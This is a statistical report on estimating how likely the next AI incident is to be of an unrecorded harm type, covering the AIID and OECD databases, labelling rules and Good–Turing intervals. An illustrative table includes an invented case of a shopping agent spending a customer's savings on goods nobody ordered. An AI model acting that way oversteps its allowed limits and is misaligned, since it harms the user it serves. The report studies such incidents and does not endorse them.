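# Estimating the unseen share of AI harm types from incident databases: exact prediction intervals and the effect of reporting bias

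## The question and the records it is asked of

AI incident databases are public collections of events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Each event counts as one *incident*, however many newspapers covered it. An incident's *kind* is the category of harm to which an analyst assigns it, such as voice-cloning fraud or wrongful arrest after a false face match. This report asks how likely it is that the next incident will be of a kind nobody has yet recorded.

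The question is older than AI. Wartime codebreakers faced a version of it when estimating how often each key in an Enigma cipher book was used, and biologists face it when they ask how much of a habitat their samples have missed. The usual illustration is an urn.

### A small urn

An urn holds 100 balls: 50 red, 30 blue, 10 green, 6 yellow, and four more that each have a colour of their own. Someone who cannot see inside draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back, six times in all. The colours noted are red, blue, red, red, green and blue. Ten balls in the urn have a colour that is not in the notes, so the chance that the next draw brings a new colour is 10%. The person drawing does not know this and can estimate it only from the six notes.

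That 10% is the *unseen share*: the probability that the next incident belongs to a kind outside the kind list. Statisticians also call it the missing mass or the uncovered probability. The *kind list*, L, is the set of kinds already recorded at a stated date, and the analyst fixes it before counting any later incidents. If p(k) is the proportion of incidents that belong to kind k, the unseen share is

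U = Σ p(k), summed over every kind k that is not in L.

Nobody knows the terms of this sum or how many there are. If U were known, 1/U would be the average number of further draws needed to see something new, which is ten for the urn above.

U depends on which balls happen to be drawn as well as on the urn. Had the fifth ball been yellow instead of green, the unseen share would have been 14%. Averaged over all possible runs of six draws from this urn, it is about 17.5%. This average is fixed by the urn and the number of draws, whereas the 10% is the unseen share for one particular set of notes. In *Extrapolation of Urn Models via Poissonization*, a paper on microbial samples, Lladser, Gouet and Reeder (2011) set out to predict the unseen share for the sample in hand. A risk analyst wants the same figure, since the analyst has one kind list, not an average over all possible lists. Because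 this target is random and unobserved, the range around it is a *prediction interval*, which is a range, computed from data, that contains an unobserved random quantity with a stated probability.

The number of kinds of harm is hard to estimate because many kinds can together make up a small share of incidents. For example, two urns might each hold a million balls, 99% of which come in the same few common colours. The remaining 10,000 balls are all violet in the first urn, but each has a colour of its own in the second. A hundred draws will miss all of these balls more than a third of the time, and it is then impossible to tell from the draws which urn they came from. If those draws include every common colour, the unseen share is 1% in both urns, but the number of unseen colours is one in the first and 10,000 in the second. Lladser and colleagues chose not to count species because a small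 fraction of an environment may hold a vast number of them, which makes any tight bound on the total suspect.

A drawback of U is that it weights kinds only by frequency. A kind that makes up one incident in ten thousand adds 0.0001 to U, whether the harm is a nuisance or a catastrophe.

### Who would use the number

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists several uses for incident information, including surfacing novel risks, evaluating safety mitigations and estimating risks for insurance policies. The unseen share, U, matters for each of these uses. If U is 20%, about twenty of the next hundred incidents will fall outside the list of kinds, compared with about two if U is 2%.

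If the unseen share is 2%, a laboratory's risk team that builds its safety tests around recorded harms can reasonably spend its next month improving those tests. If it is 20%, the team has a case for paying people to probe the system without a script. An insurer has a claims history only for recorded types of harm, and must decide whether to exclude all other types from a policy or cover them, and how much to charge if it does.

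A regulator wording a reporting duty chooses between a closed list of reportable harms and an open category. A closed list is easier to enforce, but it will miss more if the unseen share is high. Existing rules lean towards closed lists. For example, California's law on frontier AI covers only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

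There is some evidence that people in these jobs want numbers of this sort. Between January and April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 AI risk and safety professionals, including staff of banks, insurers, government bodies and universities, and found that they consistently wanted to know which harms are growing. In a survey of 44 people, many of whom had also been consulted, 95% said they would use other researchers' results if the method was sound. But these answers concern trends in harms that already have a name. Mengesha and colleagues' proposed framework compares such harms between two periods, and they state that it will not identify emergent harm mechanisms. The unseen share would fill part of that gap by showing how much is missing from the list, though not what is missing.

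### Two public databases

Two collections are large and general enough to ask the question of. They work in quite different ways.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on volunteers and editors. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a US government workshop on 14 May 2026, Sean McGregor (2026), who directs the Responsible AI Collaborative, recalled that the database was a spreadsheet in 2018. By the date of the talk, it held 6,173 reports. Anyone may submit a report, which is usually a news article but may be a court filing, an academic paper or a social media post. Human editors then decide whether it documents a new incident or adds evidence to one already on file.

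Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 (84%) came from just 123 named people. Most contributors submit what they happen to read, and some also run keyword alerts and searches. The editors look for incidents too. In mid-2026, one of them, Daniel Atherton, traced reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo back through the local press and added a group of older incidents. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors were researching at the time.

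*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident broadly, as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. An editor decides whether the system is implicated by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. A near harm is one that something outside the system prevented, as when a bank clerk stops a customer from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice. A chatbot's wrong answer does not usually qualify if nobody relies on it. The definition includes the word "alleged" because the editors record what public sources claim and do not rule on whether it is true.

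*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) used a little over 750 incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 in 2026. From May to July of that year the editors added 148 more, numbered 1471 to 1618, and by 8 September the database's front page showed number 1681. The highest number somewhat overstates the total, since editors retire a number when they merge duplicates. The September entries include incidents as different as a self-driving car running over a nesting duck in Austin and a retired couple in Georgia losing about $800,000 to a cryptocurrency fraud that used an AI-generated website.

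The second collection comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and is almost entirely automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A commercial news service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the groups tagged with AI-related concepts, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article, and if most articles in a group get a different label from the group's, the group takes that label. Another model writes a title and summary from three of the articles, compares the summary with the ten most similar existing ones, and either merges the event with one of them or opens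 a new entry. Articles can be added to an entry for up to four days, so later coverage of the same event is likely to appear as a separate entry.

The OECD defines an AI *incident* as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights or of legal obligations that protect them, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The hazard category is broad. In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included in it a warning by the investor Jaan Tallinn that unregulated AI could lead to human extinction. The monitor also listed a romance scam in Taiwan as an incident, although bank staff stopped it before the victim lost any money. The AIID's editors would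 call this near harm.

So only part of the OECD total consists of incidents in the sense used here. Of 14,530 entries, Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The OECD's own count, on the monitor's front page, was about 18,935 entries when the newest was dated 10 November 2026 and about 19,660 when the newest was dated 5 December, an increase of roughly 30 a day. The OECD does not split these newer totals into incidents and hazards. If incidents still made up 63% of the entries, as they did in the earlier count, there would now be around 12,500 of them. That is several times the size of the AIID, but some of the difference comes from the software entering the same event more than once. The OECD describes the monitor as an "automated media discourse monitor" and accepts that its entries are likely to be only a subset of what happens worldwide.

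Neither database has a single agreed list of harm types. Atherton sorted the 148 new AIID entries into ten broad groups, and the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses 14 thematic clusters. With categories this broad, almost any future incident would fit one of them, and the unseen share would be close to zero. More incidents would fall outside a finer list. Analysts therefore have to choose the categories before they calculate anything.

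### What the urn model assumes

To make a prediction from either database, an analyst has to use the *urn model*, which assumes that incidents are independent draws, with replacement, from one population whose proportions do not change. For AI harms, this assumption amounts to three conditions.

- **Independent draws.** The kind of one incident carries no information about the kind of the next. If the latest entry is a deepfake investment scam, another such scam is neither more nor less likely to follow.
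- **Fixed proportions.** Each p(k) is the same for the first incident in the database as for the next one to arrive. "With replacement" means that drawing a kind does not deplete it: one voice-cloning fraud leaves as many possible voice-cloning frauds as before.
- **Every kind drawable in its true proportion.** If 5% of all the incidents that happen are of a certain kind, then each new entry has a 5% chance of being of that kind.

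The *true unseen share* is the unseen share among all incidents that happen, recorded or not. The *reported unseen share* is the unseen share among incidents that reach the database. The two are equal when the database contains every kind of incident in its true proportion, so an interval for one is then also an interval for the other.

Lladser and colleagues assume only that some colours remain undiscovered. The analyst does not need to know how many colours there are or assume that their frequencies follow a particular curve. This makes the method attractive for AI harms, where any assumed curve would be little more than a guess.

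They had microbial data in mind. The balls in their urn are microbes from soil, gut or skin, the colours are groups of closely related organisms, and a laboratory can draw more balls by sequencing more of the sample. But they write that the method applies to any dataset that one can regard as a sample with replacement from an urn, and they suggest two uses outside ecology. One is estimating what proportion of the solutions to a molecular binding problem, in a random pool of RNA, remains unseen. The other is predicting the chance that a terrorist group will use a new tactic in its next attack. The terrorism case is much closer to AI incidents than to microbes, because the analyst cannot collect more draws on demand and has only the attacks that somebody noticed, attributed to the group and reported.

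## Deciding what counts as one incident and as a new kind

An analyst of AI incidents has to decide where one event ends and which kind it belongs to, unlike someone drawing balls from an urn, who can see that each is one ball and what colour it is. These decisions alone can move the unseen share from zero to nearly 100%, so they come first in the procedure.

### Where one incident ends

Under the rules Atherton and McGregor set out for the AIID, a lawsuit, recall or apology that follows an event adds a report to the existing incident instead of opening a new one. If a local newspaper writes that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the database gains two reports but only one incident. In spring 2026, the database held roughly four reports for every incident. An analyst who counted reports would give a widely covered event many times the weight of an obscure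 one.

It is harder to decide whether similar events are one incident or several. The incidents that Atherton listed for May to July 2026 include two frauds in which scammers used AI-generated pictures of a missing dog to ask its owners in Florida for a vet's fee. Each fraud has its own incident number, but a single number covers several Waymo robotaxis that drove into closed motorway construction zones in Arizona and California. Another covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom the company's moderation software reportedly banned by mistake. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families, and Paeth and colleagues note that this could count as one incident or as one for every family.

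Since October 2026 the editors' guide has explicitly allowed a disinformation campaign and one of the events within it to have separate incident numbers if both records are useful, so an analyst who counts every number will count that event twice.

### Repeats that editors merge

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the example of a face recognition system at a checkpoint that misidentifies one person after another. Editors who wrote up each case separately would soon run out of time, so the paper introduced the *variant*, an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already on file. Editors can collect variants under the first incident. They can do the same for text and image generators, which the paper says produce thousands of unreported incidents. Under the current guide, editors may still open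 a new incident if merging would hide different actors, places or institutional responses.

Merging saves labour but raises the apparent unseen share. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen after the analyst has fixed the kind list, and 10 of them are of kinds outside it. The unseen share among these incidents is 10/1,000, or 1%. Now suppose editors fold 800 repeats into earlier entries. Only 200 new entries remain, the same 10 are still outside the list, and the share is 10/200, or 5%. More generally, if editors fold a fraction r of all incidents into earlier entries, and every one of those belongs to a listed kind, then

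apparent unseen share = U / (1 − r).

With U = 1% and r = 0.8, this gives 5%.

Both figures are correct, but an insurer that pays for each event needs the 1%, while an editor who wants to know how likely the next entry is to need a new category needs the 5%. An incident here means one event, so the unseen share is 1%. An analyst who has only the merged entries needs r to recover that figure, and cannot get r from the database for harms that nobody reports one by one.

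### Entries that are not single events

The OECD monitor has the opposite fault, in that it can count one incident more than once. Because its window is four days, a lawsuit or an inquest months later tends to start a second entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and stories that described no particular event. For 2024, eight entries yielded one case.

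Mengesha and colleagues use "composite narrative" for the second sort of entry, an article about a pattern, a warning or a statistic. The AIID's 12 matches for 2025 also included three composites, along with six individual cases and three reports of safety tests. One composite was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. A language model estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations in total, largely because of two of the composites. Such an entry can't sensibly be treated as either one draw from an urn or 100,000 draws.

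Duplicates matter most for rare kinds. The simplest estimate of the unseen share depends on how many kinds appear exactly once in the record. If the software enters a kind's only event twice, the kind appears to have occurred twice and drops out of the count, so the estimate is too low.

### Closed lists

After deciding what counts as one incident, the analyst must assign each incident a kind. One option is a closed list, where the labeller picks from a fixed set of categories. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes a closed list with 7 domains of risk and 24 subdomains. The repository, a catalogue of published AI risks, also has a tracker in which a language model assigns every AIID incident to one of these categories.

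If the labeller must choose one category and every category already contains an incident, the unseen share is zero by construction. This is true of the seven domains, since the repository drew at least one AIID incident from each for a test in June 2026. For subdomains, the unseen share cannot exceed the combined probability of those still empty.

Even a subdomain can be very broad. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* assigned 426 incidents to the domain of malicious actors, and 329 of them (77%) fell into a single subdomain, "Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation". The tracker would count a new method of fraud in that same subdomain, so its figures would not show that the method was new.

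Closed lists also change. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) counted 23 subdomains in April 2025, and there are now 24. The tracker's separate scale for the severity of harm began with ten categories, and the MIT AI Risk Repository has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. An analyst who took kinds from this scale would have found no new kinds until its makers revised it, and then three at once, regardless of when those harms first occurred.

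The ten original categories came from a framework by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Its common categories include harm to physical health, financial loss, property damage, biased treatment and violations of privacy. CSET lets users add categories because new types of harm could emerge.

For some questions, CSET's annotators choose from a fixed set of answers that includes "other" and "unclear". They can label a new kind of incident "other", but they rarely need to. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, only three of 268 labels for an incident's economic sector are "other". Once one incident has this label, the next incident given it seems to belong to a recorded kind, even if the two have nothing in common. The analyst therefore has to read every incident labelled "other" and give each kind its own name.

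### Lists that can grow

The alternative is to let labellers create categories as they go. Pittaras and McGregor did this with the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. GMF records what an AI system was for, how it worked and why it failed, and it had no predefined answers for any of these. An annotator who meets an unfamiliar cause of failure writes a short name and description for it. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF*, the cause annotators were most often nearly certain of is "Generalization Failure", with 68 incidents, followed by "Unsafe Exposure or Access", with 47.

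An open list can include a new kind as soon as it appears, so it is the better model for estimating an unseen share. But the GMF is a poor list of harm types because it sorts incidents by technical cause rather than by harm. As Paeth and colleagues point out, it does not suit cases where nothing malfunctioned, such as a deepfake that works as its maker intended. This is a large gap, since the MIT AI Risk Repository attributes 57% of the incidents reported in 2025 to malicious actors.

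The GMF also gives an incident several labels. For the first 41 incidents, Pittaras and McGregor recorded an average of 3.78 failure causes per incident, and marked about half of all labels "potential" rather than "known". Harm categories can also overlap, since one event can cause both injury and financial loss. Each ball in the urn has only one colour, so the analyst needs a rule that gives each incident a single kind.

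Pittaras and McGregor say annotators needed 20 to 30 minutes per incident while they were still inventing labels, but only three to five minutes once suitable labels existed. A tired annotator therefore has a reason to reuse an old label when a new one would fit better, which would lower the unseen share.

### Ten incidents at two levels of detail

The level of detail in the list of kinds matters more than whether the list is open or closed. Of the ten invented incidents below, the first six are on record when the analyst fixes the list, and the last four arrive later.

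| | Incident | Broad label | Fine label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caller clones a daughter's voice and demands a ransom | Financial loss | Cloned relative, ransom, phone |
| 2 | Deepfake of a minister advertises a fake investment | Financial loss | Deepfake politician, investment, advert |
| 3 | Robotaxi hits a cyclist | Physical injury | Robotaxi, cyclist |
| 4 | Delivery robot hits a pedestrian | Physical injury | Delivery robot, pedestrian |
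| 5 | Lawyer's brief cites invented cases | False record | Invented case, court brief |
| 6 | Newspaper prints an invented quotation | False record | Invented quotation, newspaper |
| 7 | Caller clones a grandson's voice and asks for bail money | Financial loss | Cloned relative, bail, phone |
| 8 | Robotaxi hits a pedestrian | Physical injury | Robotaxi, pedestrian |
| 9 | Ministry's report cites invented studies | False record | Invented study, government report |
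| 10 | Shopping agent spends a customer's savings on goods nobody ordered | Financial loss | Shopping agent, unordered goods |

None of the four later incidents is new under the broad labels, and all four are new under the fine ones. Neither result is much use. The broad labels don't mark the shopping agent as new, though it is the one incident here that a safety team would want to hear about. The fine labels do, but they also count a request for bail money and a ransom demand as different kinds of harm. With labels this fine, new kinds will keep appearing as long as incidents differ in their details.

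A middle level would group incidents by the harm and what the AI system did to cause it. The six recorded incidents then fall into four kinds: voice-cloning fraud, deepfake advertising fraud, collision with a person, and invented sources. Incidents 7, 8 and 9 fit these kinds and incident 10 does not, so one of these four incidents is of a new kind.

There is no single correct level of detail for defining kinds of harm, but the best guide is whether adding a new kind would change what somebody does. A team that already tests for voice cloning doesn't need a new test for a scam that clones a grandson's voice, but it does need one for an AI agent that spends money without being asked. A regulator drafting a short list of reportable harms may find broader kinds sufficient. In either case, readers need the list of kinds to interpret a figure for the unseen share.

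### How well labellers agree

A finer list also gives labellers more chances to disagree. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of this problem. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently labelled ten AIID incidents from their reports, then settled their differences to produce a joint answer. Eight language models labelled the same incidents, and the study compared how often each model matched the joint answer with how often the two reviewers had matched each other.

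On the seven domains, most models did about as well as the reviewers, and only Gemini 3 Flash Preview was clearly better. On the 24 subdomains, the models that did worse than the reviewers were behind by about one incident. The study also ran each model three times on the same material. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, giving the same answer 94% of the time on average across five classification schemes, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

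Ten incidents are too few to measure agreement precisely. If two labellers agree on eight of the ten, the standard 95% confidence interval for their underlying rate of agreement runs from 44% to 97%. Even agreement on all ten would be compatible with a rate as low as 69%. The sample was also not random. It contained one incident from each domain and a second from each of the three most common domains, whereas fraud makes up a large share of the database.

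The pilot has a more serious limitation for estimating the unseen share. The models had to choose one of the existing categories, so even a perfect score would show only that they can apply those categories, not that they can tell when an incident falls outside them.

### How one wrong label creates a false kind

Suppose the record holds 50 voice-cloning frauds, and in one of them the caller imitated a politician. If a labeller files that one under "political impersonation", a category with nothing else in it, the record gains a kind that has occurred exactly once, even though no new kind of harm has occurred. The simple estimate rises with the number of such kinds, so a single labelling error raises it.

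Mistakes in the other direction do not cancel this out, because nearly all incidents belong to listed kinds. Take 1,000 later incidents, of which 990 are of listed kinds and 10 are not. If labellers wrongly place 1% of the 990 outside the list, about ten false novelties join the ten real ones and the apparent unseen share doubles to 2%. The opposite mistake can hide ten incidents at most. In symbols, if e is the chance that a labeller places a listed kind outside the list, and h the chance that a labeller forces a new kind into it, then

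apparent unseen share = (1 − h)U + e(1 − U).

When U is small, e has to be much smaller than U, but the error rates on record are high. Before November 2024, the OECD monitor used an older model to sort incidents into seven types of harm. The OECD's *Event Registry data* gives that model's score on test examples as 57%. The OECD has since changed its method and is relabelling the older entries.

Open lists can also produce false kinds when two people give one thing different names. In a worked example about a translation error, Pittaras and McGregor use the label "Limited Training Data". The database's current list of common failure causes has "Limited Dataset", which probably means the same thing. If both names stayed in use, one cause would count as two.

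### Rules to fix before counting

An analyst who chooses the rules after seeing the incidents can arrive at almost any figure. The following should be in writing first.

1. Save a dated copy of the database and order incidents by the date they entered it. Event dates will not do, because editors add old events: one of the AIID's additions in mid-2026 was an alleged wrongful arrest from June 2021.
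2. Count each separately documented event once, including repeats that editors have merged, if the records allow it. Attach lawsuits, recalls and follow-up articles to the original event. Count a campaign only if none of its events has an entry of its own.
3. Leave out hazards, safety tests and composite stories.
4. State the level of detail in one sentence, such as "the harm, and what the AI system did to bring it about", with examples of incidents that do and do not share a kind. Name one coarser and one finer list in advance and publish results for those too.
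5. Give every incident exactly one kind. Where there are several harms, use a fixed order of priority. Choosing the most severe harm is risky, since the two reviewers in the MIT pilot scored only 0.31 for agreement on severity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
6. Let labellers answer "none of these". Anyone who does so must name the proposed kind, describe it and quote the passage in the report that supports it.
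7. Have a second person label every proposed new kind independently, and check its name against the whole list for synonyms. Check a random sample of the other incidents as well, to catch new kinds that somebody forced into old categories. Neither labeller should know which incidents came after the cut-off.
8. Label old and new incidents with the same instructions and, if a language model does the work, the same version of it. Mylius notes that automated labelling makes it practical to reclassify a whole archive. If the list or the model changes, relabel everything and start the count again.

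## Estimating the unseen share from kinds seen once

Once every incident has a label, the simplest estimate of the unseen share takes a single division. Count the kinds that appear exactly once in the record, N₁, and divide by the number of incidents, n:

estimated unseen share = N₁ / n.

In a hypothetical record of 400 incidents, 8 of the 40 kinds appear once, 5 appear twice, and 27 appear three times or more. The estimated unseen share is 8/400, or 2%.

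Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. Alan Turing devised it during the Second World War while working on the Enigma cipher, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953). Good credited Turing with the formula and an intuitive demonstration of it. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025), Good later forgot how the demonstration went, and it is now lost. Good's own proof used Bayes's theorem. He wrote about animal species but thought the results would also apply to literary vocabulary, chess openings and accident proneness.

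### Leaving out one incident at a time

*Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes, 2026) gives a simple derivation of the formula. We remove each of the 400 incidents in turn and check whether its kind appears among the other 399. If it does not, the incident would have been new to an analyst who had seen only those 399.

A removed incident is of a kind not found among the other 399 exactly when that kind appears once in the full record. This is true of eight of the 400 incidents, or 2%. Under the urn model, each incident is equally likely to have come last, so the 2% estimates the chance that an incident arriving after 399 others is of a new kind.

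The algebra gives the same answer. A kind with proportion p appears exactly once in n incidents with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives its average contribution to the estimate, p(1 − p)^(n−1). But (1 − p)^(n−1) is also the probability that n − 1 incidents all miss this kind, so the same expression is its average contribution to the unseen share after n − 1 incidents. Adding up all kinds,

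E[N₁/n] = Σ p(k)(1 − p(k))^(n−1) = E[U after n − 1 incidents],

where E means the average over all records that the population could have produced.

For example, a kind that makes up one incident in 400 has a 37% chance of appearing exactly once in 400 incidents and a 37% chance of not appearing at all. Kinds about this rare are missed about as often as they are seen once, so an analyst can count those seen once to estimate how many were missed.

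The estimate is poor when N₁, the number of kinds seen once, is very small. In the six draws from the urn of 100 balls, green was the only color seen exactly once, so the estimate was 1/6, or 17%, while the true unseen share was 10%. Good wrote that the results become more applicable as N₁ grows.

### Robbins's version and its error

The formula is slightly too high on average, because its average equals the average unseen share after n − 1 incidents instead of n. The excess is never more than 1/n, which is 0.25 percentage points in the 400-incident example. In 1968, Herbert Robbins removed this excess by using one more incident. His estimate is the number of kinds seen once among n + 1 incidents, divided by n + 1, and its average equals the average unseen share after n incidents. If incident 401 belongs to a kind already seen at least twice, Robbins's estimate is 8/401, or 1.995%. Cohen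 and Sackrowitz (1990), in *Admissibility of Estimators of the Probability of Unobserved Outcomes*, treat the two versions as essentially the same.

Robbins also proved an upper bound on the mean squared error, which is the squared gap between the estimate and U, averaged over all possible records. Chatterjee and colleagues give this bound as 1/n for any population, and prove a looser one of 5/(n − 2) by their own method. Robbins's bound can't be lowered much, because for large n some populations produce a mean squared error of at least 0.6/n. With 400 incidents, 1/n is 0.0025, and its square root is 0.05. The typical error is therefore at most five percentage points, a bound more than twice as large as an estimate of 2%.

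A more awkward problem is that an estimate can be right on average and still move in the wrong direction. Suppose an urn holds four equally common colours and somebody draws three balls, replacing each one:

| Result of three draws | Chance of this result | Good–Turing estimate | True unseen share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different colours | 37.5% | 100% | 25% |
| Two alike, one different | 56.25% | 33% | 50% |
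| All alike | 6.25% | 0% | 75% |

The estimate is highest when the unseen share is lowest. If the draws happen to find more colours, the true unseen share falls, but the estimate rises because most of those colours have appeared only once.

In 1979, Starr showed that Robbins's estimate can have a strong negative correlation with the unseen share. Starr's own version uses several extra incidents and gives some weight to kinds seen twice or more. It has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate, but Lladser and colleagues point out that it can have the same negative correlation when the extra incidents are few compared with the original record. If the last two of the 400 incidents are the extra ones, the five kinds seen twice add only 0.006 of a percentage point to the estimate.

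### Esty's approximate interval

A range around the 2% has to allow for chance in both the estimate and the unseen share. The usual formula comes from Esty (1983), in *A Normal Limit Law for a Nonparametric Estimator of the Coverage*. In the form that Chang and colleagues give, with N₂ for the number of kinds seen twice, the 95% interval is

N₁/n ± (1.96/n) × √(N₁ + 2N₂ − N₁²/n).

Under the root, N₁ reflects chance variation in how many kinds appear once. The term 2N₂ reflects variation in the unseen share itself. In the example,

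- N₁ + 2N₂ = 8 + 10 = 18
- N₁²/n = 64/400 = 0.16
- √17.84 = 4.224
- 1.96 × 4.224/400 = 0.0207.

The interval is 2% plus or minus 2.07 points, or −0.07% to 4.07%. A probability cannot be negative, so the analyst would report 0% to 4.1%.

This interval assumes the urn model and an error that roughly follows a normal curve, which requires many rare kinds. Zhang and Huang (2008), in *A sufficient normality condition for Turing's formula*, found that Esty's result fails if the population stays fixed while the sample grows. They gave a different condition under which a normal approximation holds for some fixed populations. The resulting interval is almost the same as Esty's but omits the last term under the root, which widens it to plus or minus 2.08 points here. In simulations by Chang and colleagues, it contained the true value more often than Esty's, sometimes by a large margin.

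When there are few rare kinds, a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, describes N₁ better than a normal curve does. Esty (1982) used this approach in *Confidence Intervals for the Coverage of Low Coverage Samples*. Chang and colleagues' Poisson interval runs from 0.9% to 3.9% in the example. They suggest using it when √(N₁ + 2N₂) is below 2, and the normal interval otherwise. Here the value is 4.2, so they would use the normal interval.

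The two intervals nearly agree at their upper ends but differ at their lower ends. An unseen share of 3.9% means a new kind appears about once every 25 incidents, 0.9% means about once every 116, and zero means no new kind will ever appear. Lladser and colleagues object to Esty's interval because the ratio between its two ends can vary erratically or be undefined when its centre is no larger than its half-width.

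The normal interval also fails if no kind appears exactly once or twice, because it shrinks to the single point zero, as if the list of kinds were certainly complete. With 400 incidents, the Poisson interval would still extend to 0.9%.

Chang and colleagues know of no exact interval for a record of fixed size, but Lladser and colleagues obtain an exact interval by letting the number of later incidents vary.

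### Intervals that hold for every population

An analyst who does not want to assume anything about rare kinds can use a result by McAllester and Ortiz from 2003. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, state it as follows. With probability at least 1 − γ, the gap between the estimate and the unseen share is no larger than

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n).

For a 95% interval, γ is 0.05 and ln(4/γ) is 4.38. With 400 incidents, the limit is 0.256, so the interval is 2% plus or minus about 26 points, which in practice means 0% to 28%. With 1,460 incidents, the number Mengesha and colleagues found in the AIID, the limit is about 13 points. Reducing it to one point would take about 257,000 incidents.

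The interval's width comes from adding three allowances. At 400 incidents, it allows the unseen share to be up to 10.5 percentage points from its average, the estimate to be up to 14.8 points from its average, and the two averages to differ by up to a quarter of a point. Each allowance must cover the least favourable population. The interval still depends on the urn model, so its coverage is not guaranteed if reporting is unequal.

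Robbins's limit on the mean squared error gives a similar interval through Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its target. For 400 incidents, the 95% interval is plus or minus 22 points, slightly narrower than the McAllester–Ortiz interval. The 99% interval is much wider, at plus or minus 50 points compared with 30 for the McAllester–Ortiz interval.

Kalai and colleagues used the McAllester–Ortiz result to study false statements by language models. They argue that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training data appear only once, the model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays after its initial training. Facts seen once have the same role in their proof as kinds seen once have here.

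Some tighter results take more account of the population. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, show that the variance of the unseen share U is at most about 2/n² times the expected number of kinds seen twice. If that expected number is five, the standard deviation of U is at most about 0.8 points. But an analyst knows only the observed number, which may differ from the expected one.

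Knowing the total number of kinds would also help. Berend and Kontorovich (2018) show in *The Missing Mass Problem* that if only K kinds exist and n is larger than K, the average unseen share is at most K/(2.718n). For a closed list of 24 subdomains and 400 incidents, this limit is 2.2%, and it can be calculated without looking at the incidents. If the number of kinds is unlimited, no such limit exists, and the average unseen share can fall arbitrarily slowly as n grows.

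### Why small unseen shares are hard to estimate

If the true share is 1% and the estimate is 2%, the error is only one percentage point, but the analyst expects new kinds to arrive twice as often as they do. For an insurer setting a price, the *relative error*, the size of the error divided by the true share, matters more than the error in percentage points.

Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no method can guarantee a small relative error in estimating the unseen share for every population, however many incidents there are. Their proof uses pairs of populations that can produce the same record but have different unseen shares.

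In one such pair of populations, kinds A and B together make up 1% of incidents, and all kinds rarer than both make up another 1%. In the first population, A makes up 0.25% and B 0.75%. In the second, these shares are swapped. Suppose the record contains A and every kind more common than both, but neither B nor any of the rarer kinds. The unseen share is then 1.75% in the first population and 1.25% in the second. Any formula uses only the record, so it gives the same estimate for both populations and must be wrong by at least a sixth of the true share in one of them.

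More incidents would eventually settle this case. Mossel and Ohannessian therefore built a population with the same ambiguity at every level, each level half as common as the one before. Once the record is long enough to resolve one pair, the next pair is ambiguous. The relative error and the probability that their theorem guarantees are both only 0.0001, so it does not show that large errors are common, though they made no serious attempt to find the largest values possible.

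The populations in the proof have a light tail, meaning that proportions fall off quickly and few kinds share any given level of rarity. A heavy-tailed population has many rare kinds, as a language has many rare words. N₁ then keeps growing with the record, and its random variation shrinks relative to its size. Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that the ratio of the Good–Turing estimate to the unseen share approaches 1 in such populations. Ohannessian and Dahleh (2010) studied light-tailed populations and found conditions under which an estimate that ignores the data does as well as the Good–Turing estimate.

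For example, with a record of 400 incidents, the estimate can only be a multiple of 0.25%. If the average unseen share is 0.1%, the expected number of kinds seen once is 0.4, so at least 60% of possible records contain none and give an estimate of zero. A record with exactly one gives 0.25%, two and a half times the average unseen share.

### Forecasting the number of new kinds

A team planning ahead may want to know how many new kinds will appear in the next m incidents, which statisticians call the unseen species problem. Multiplying m by the unseen share can overestimate this number, because two of those incidents may belong to the same new kind.

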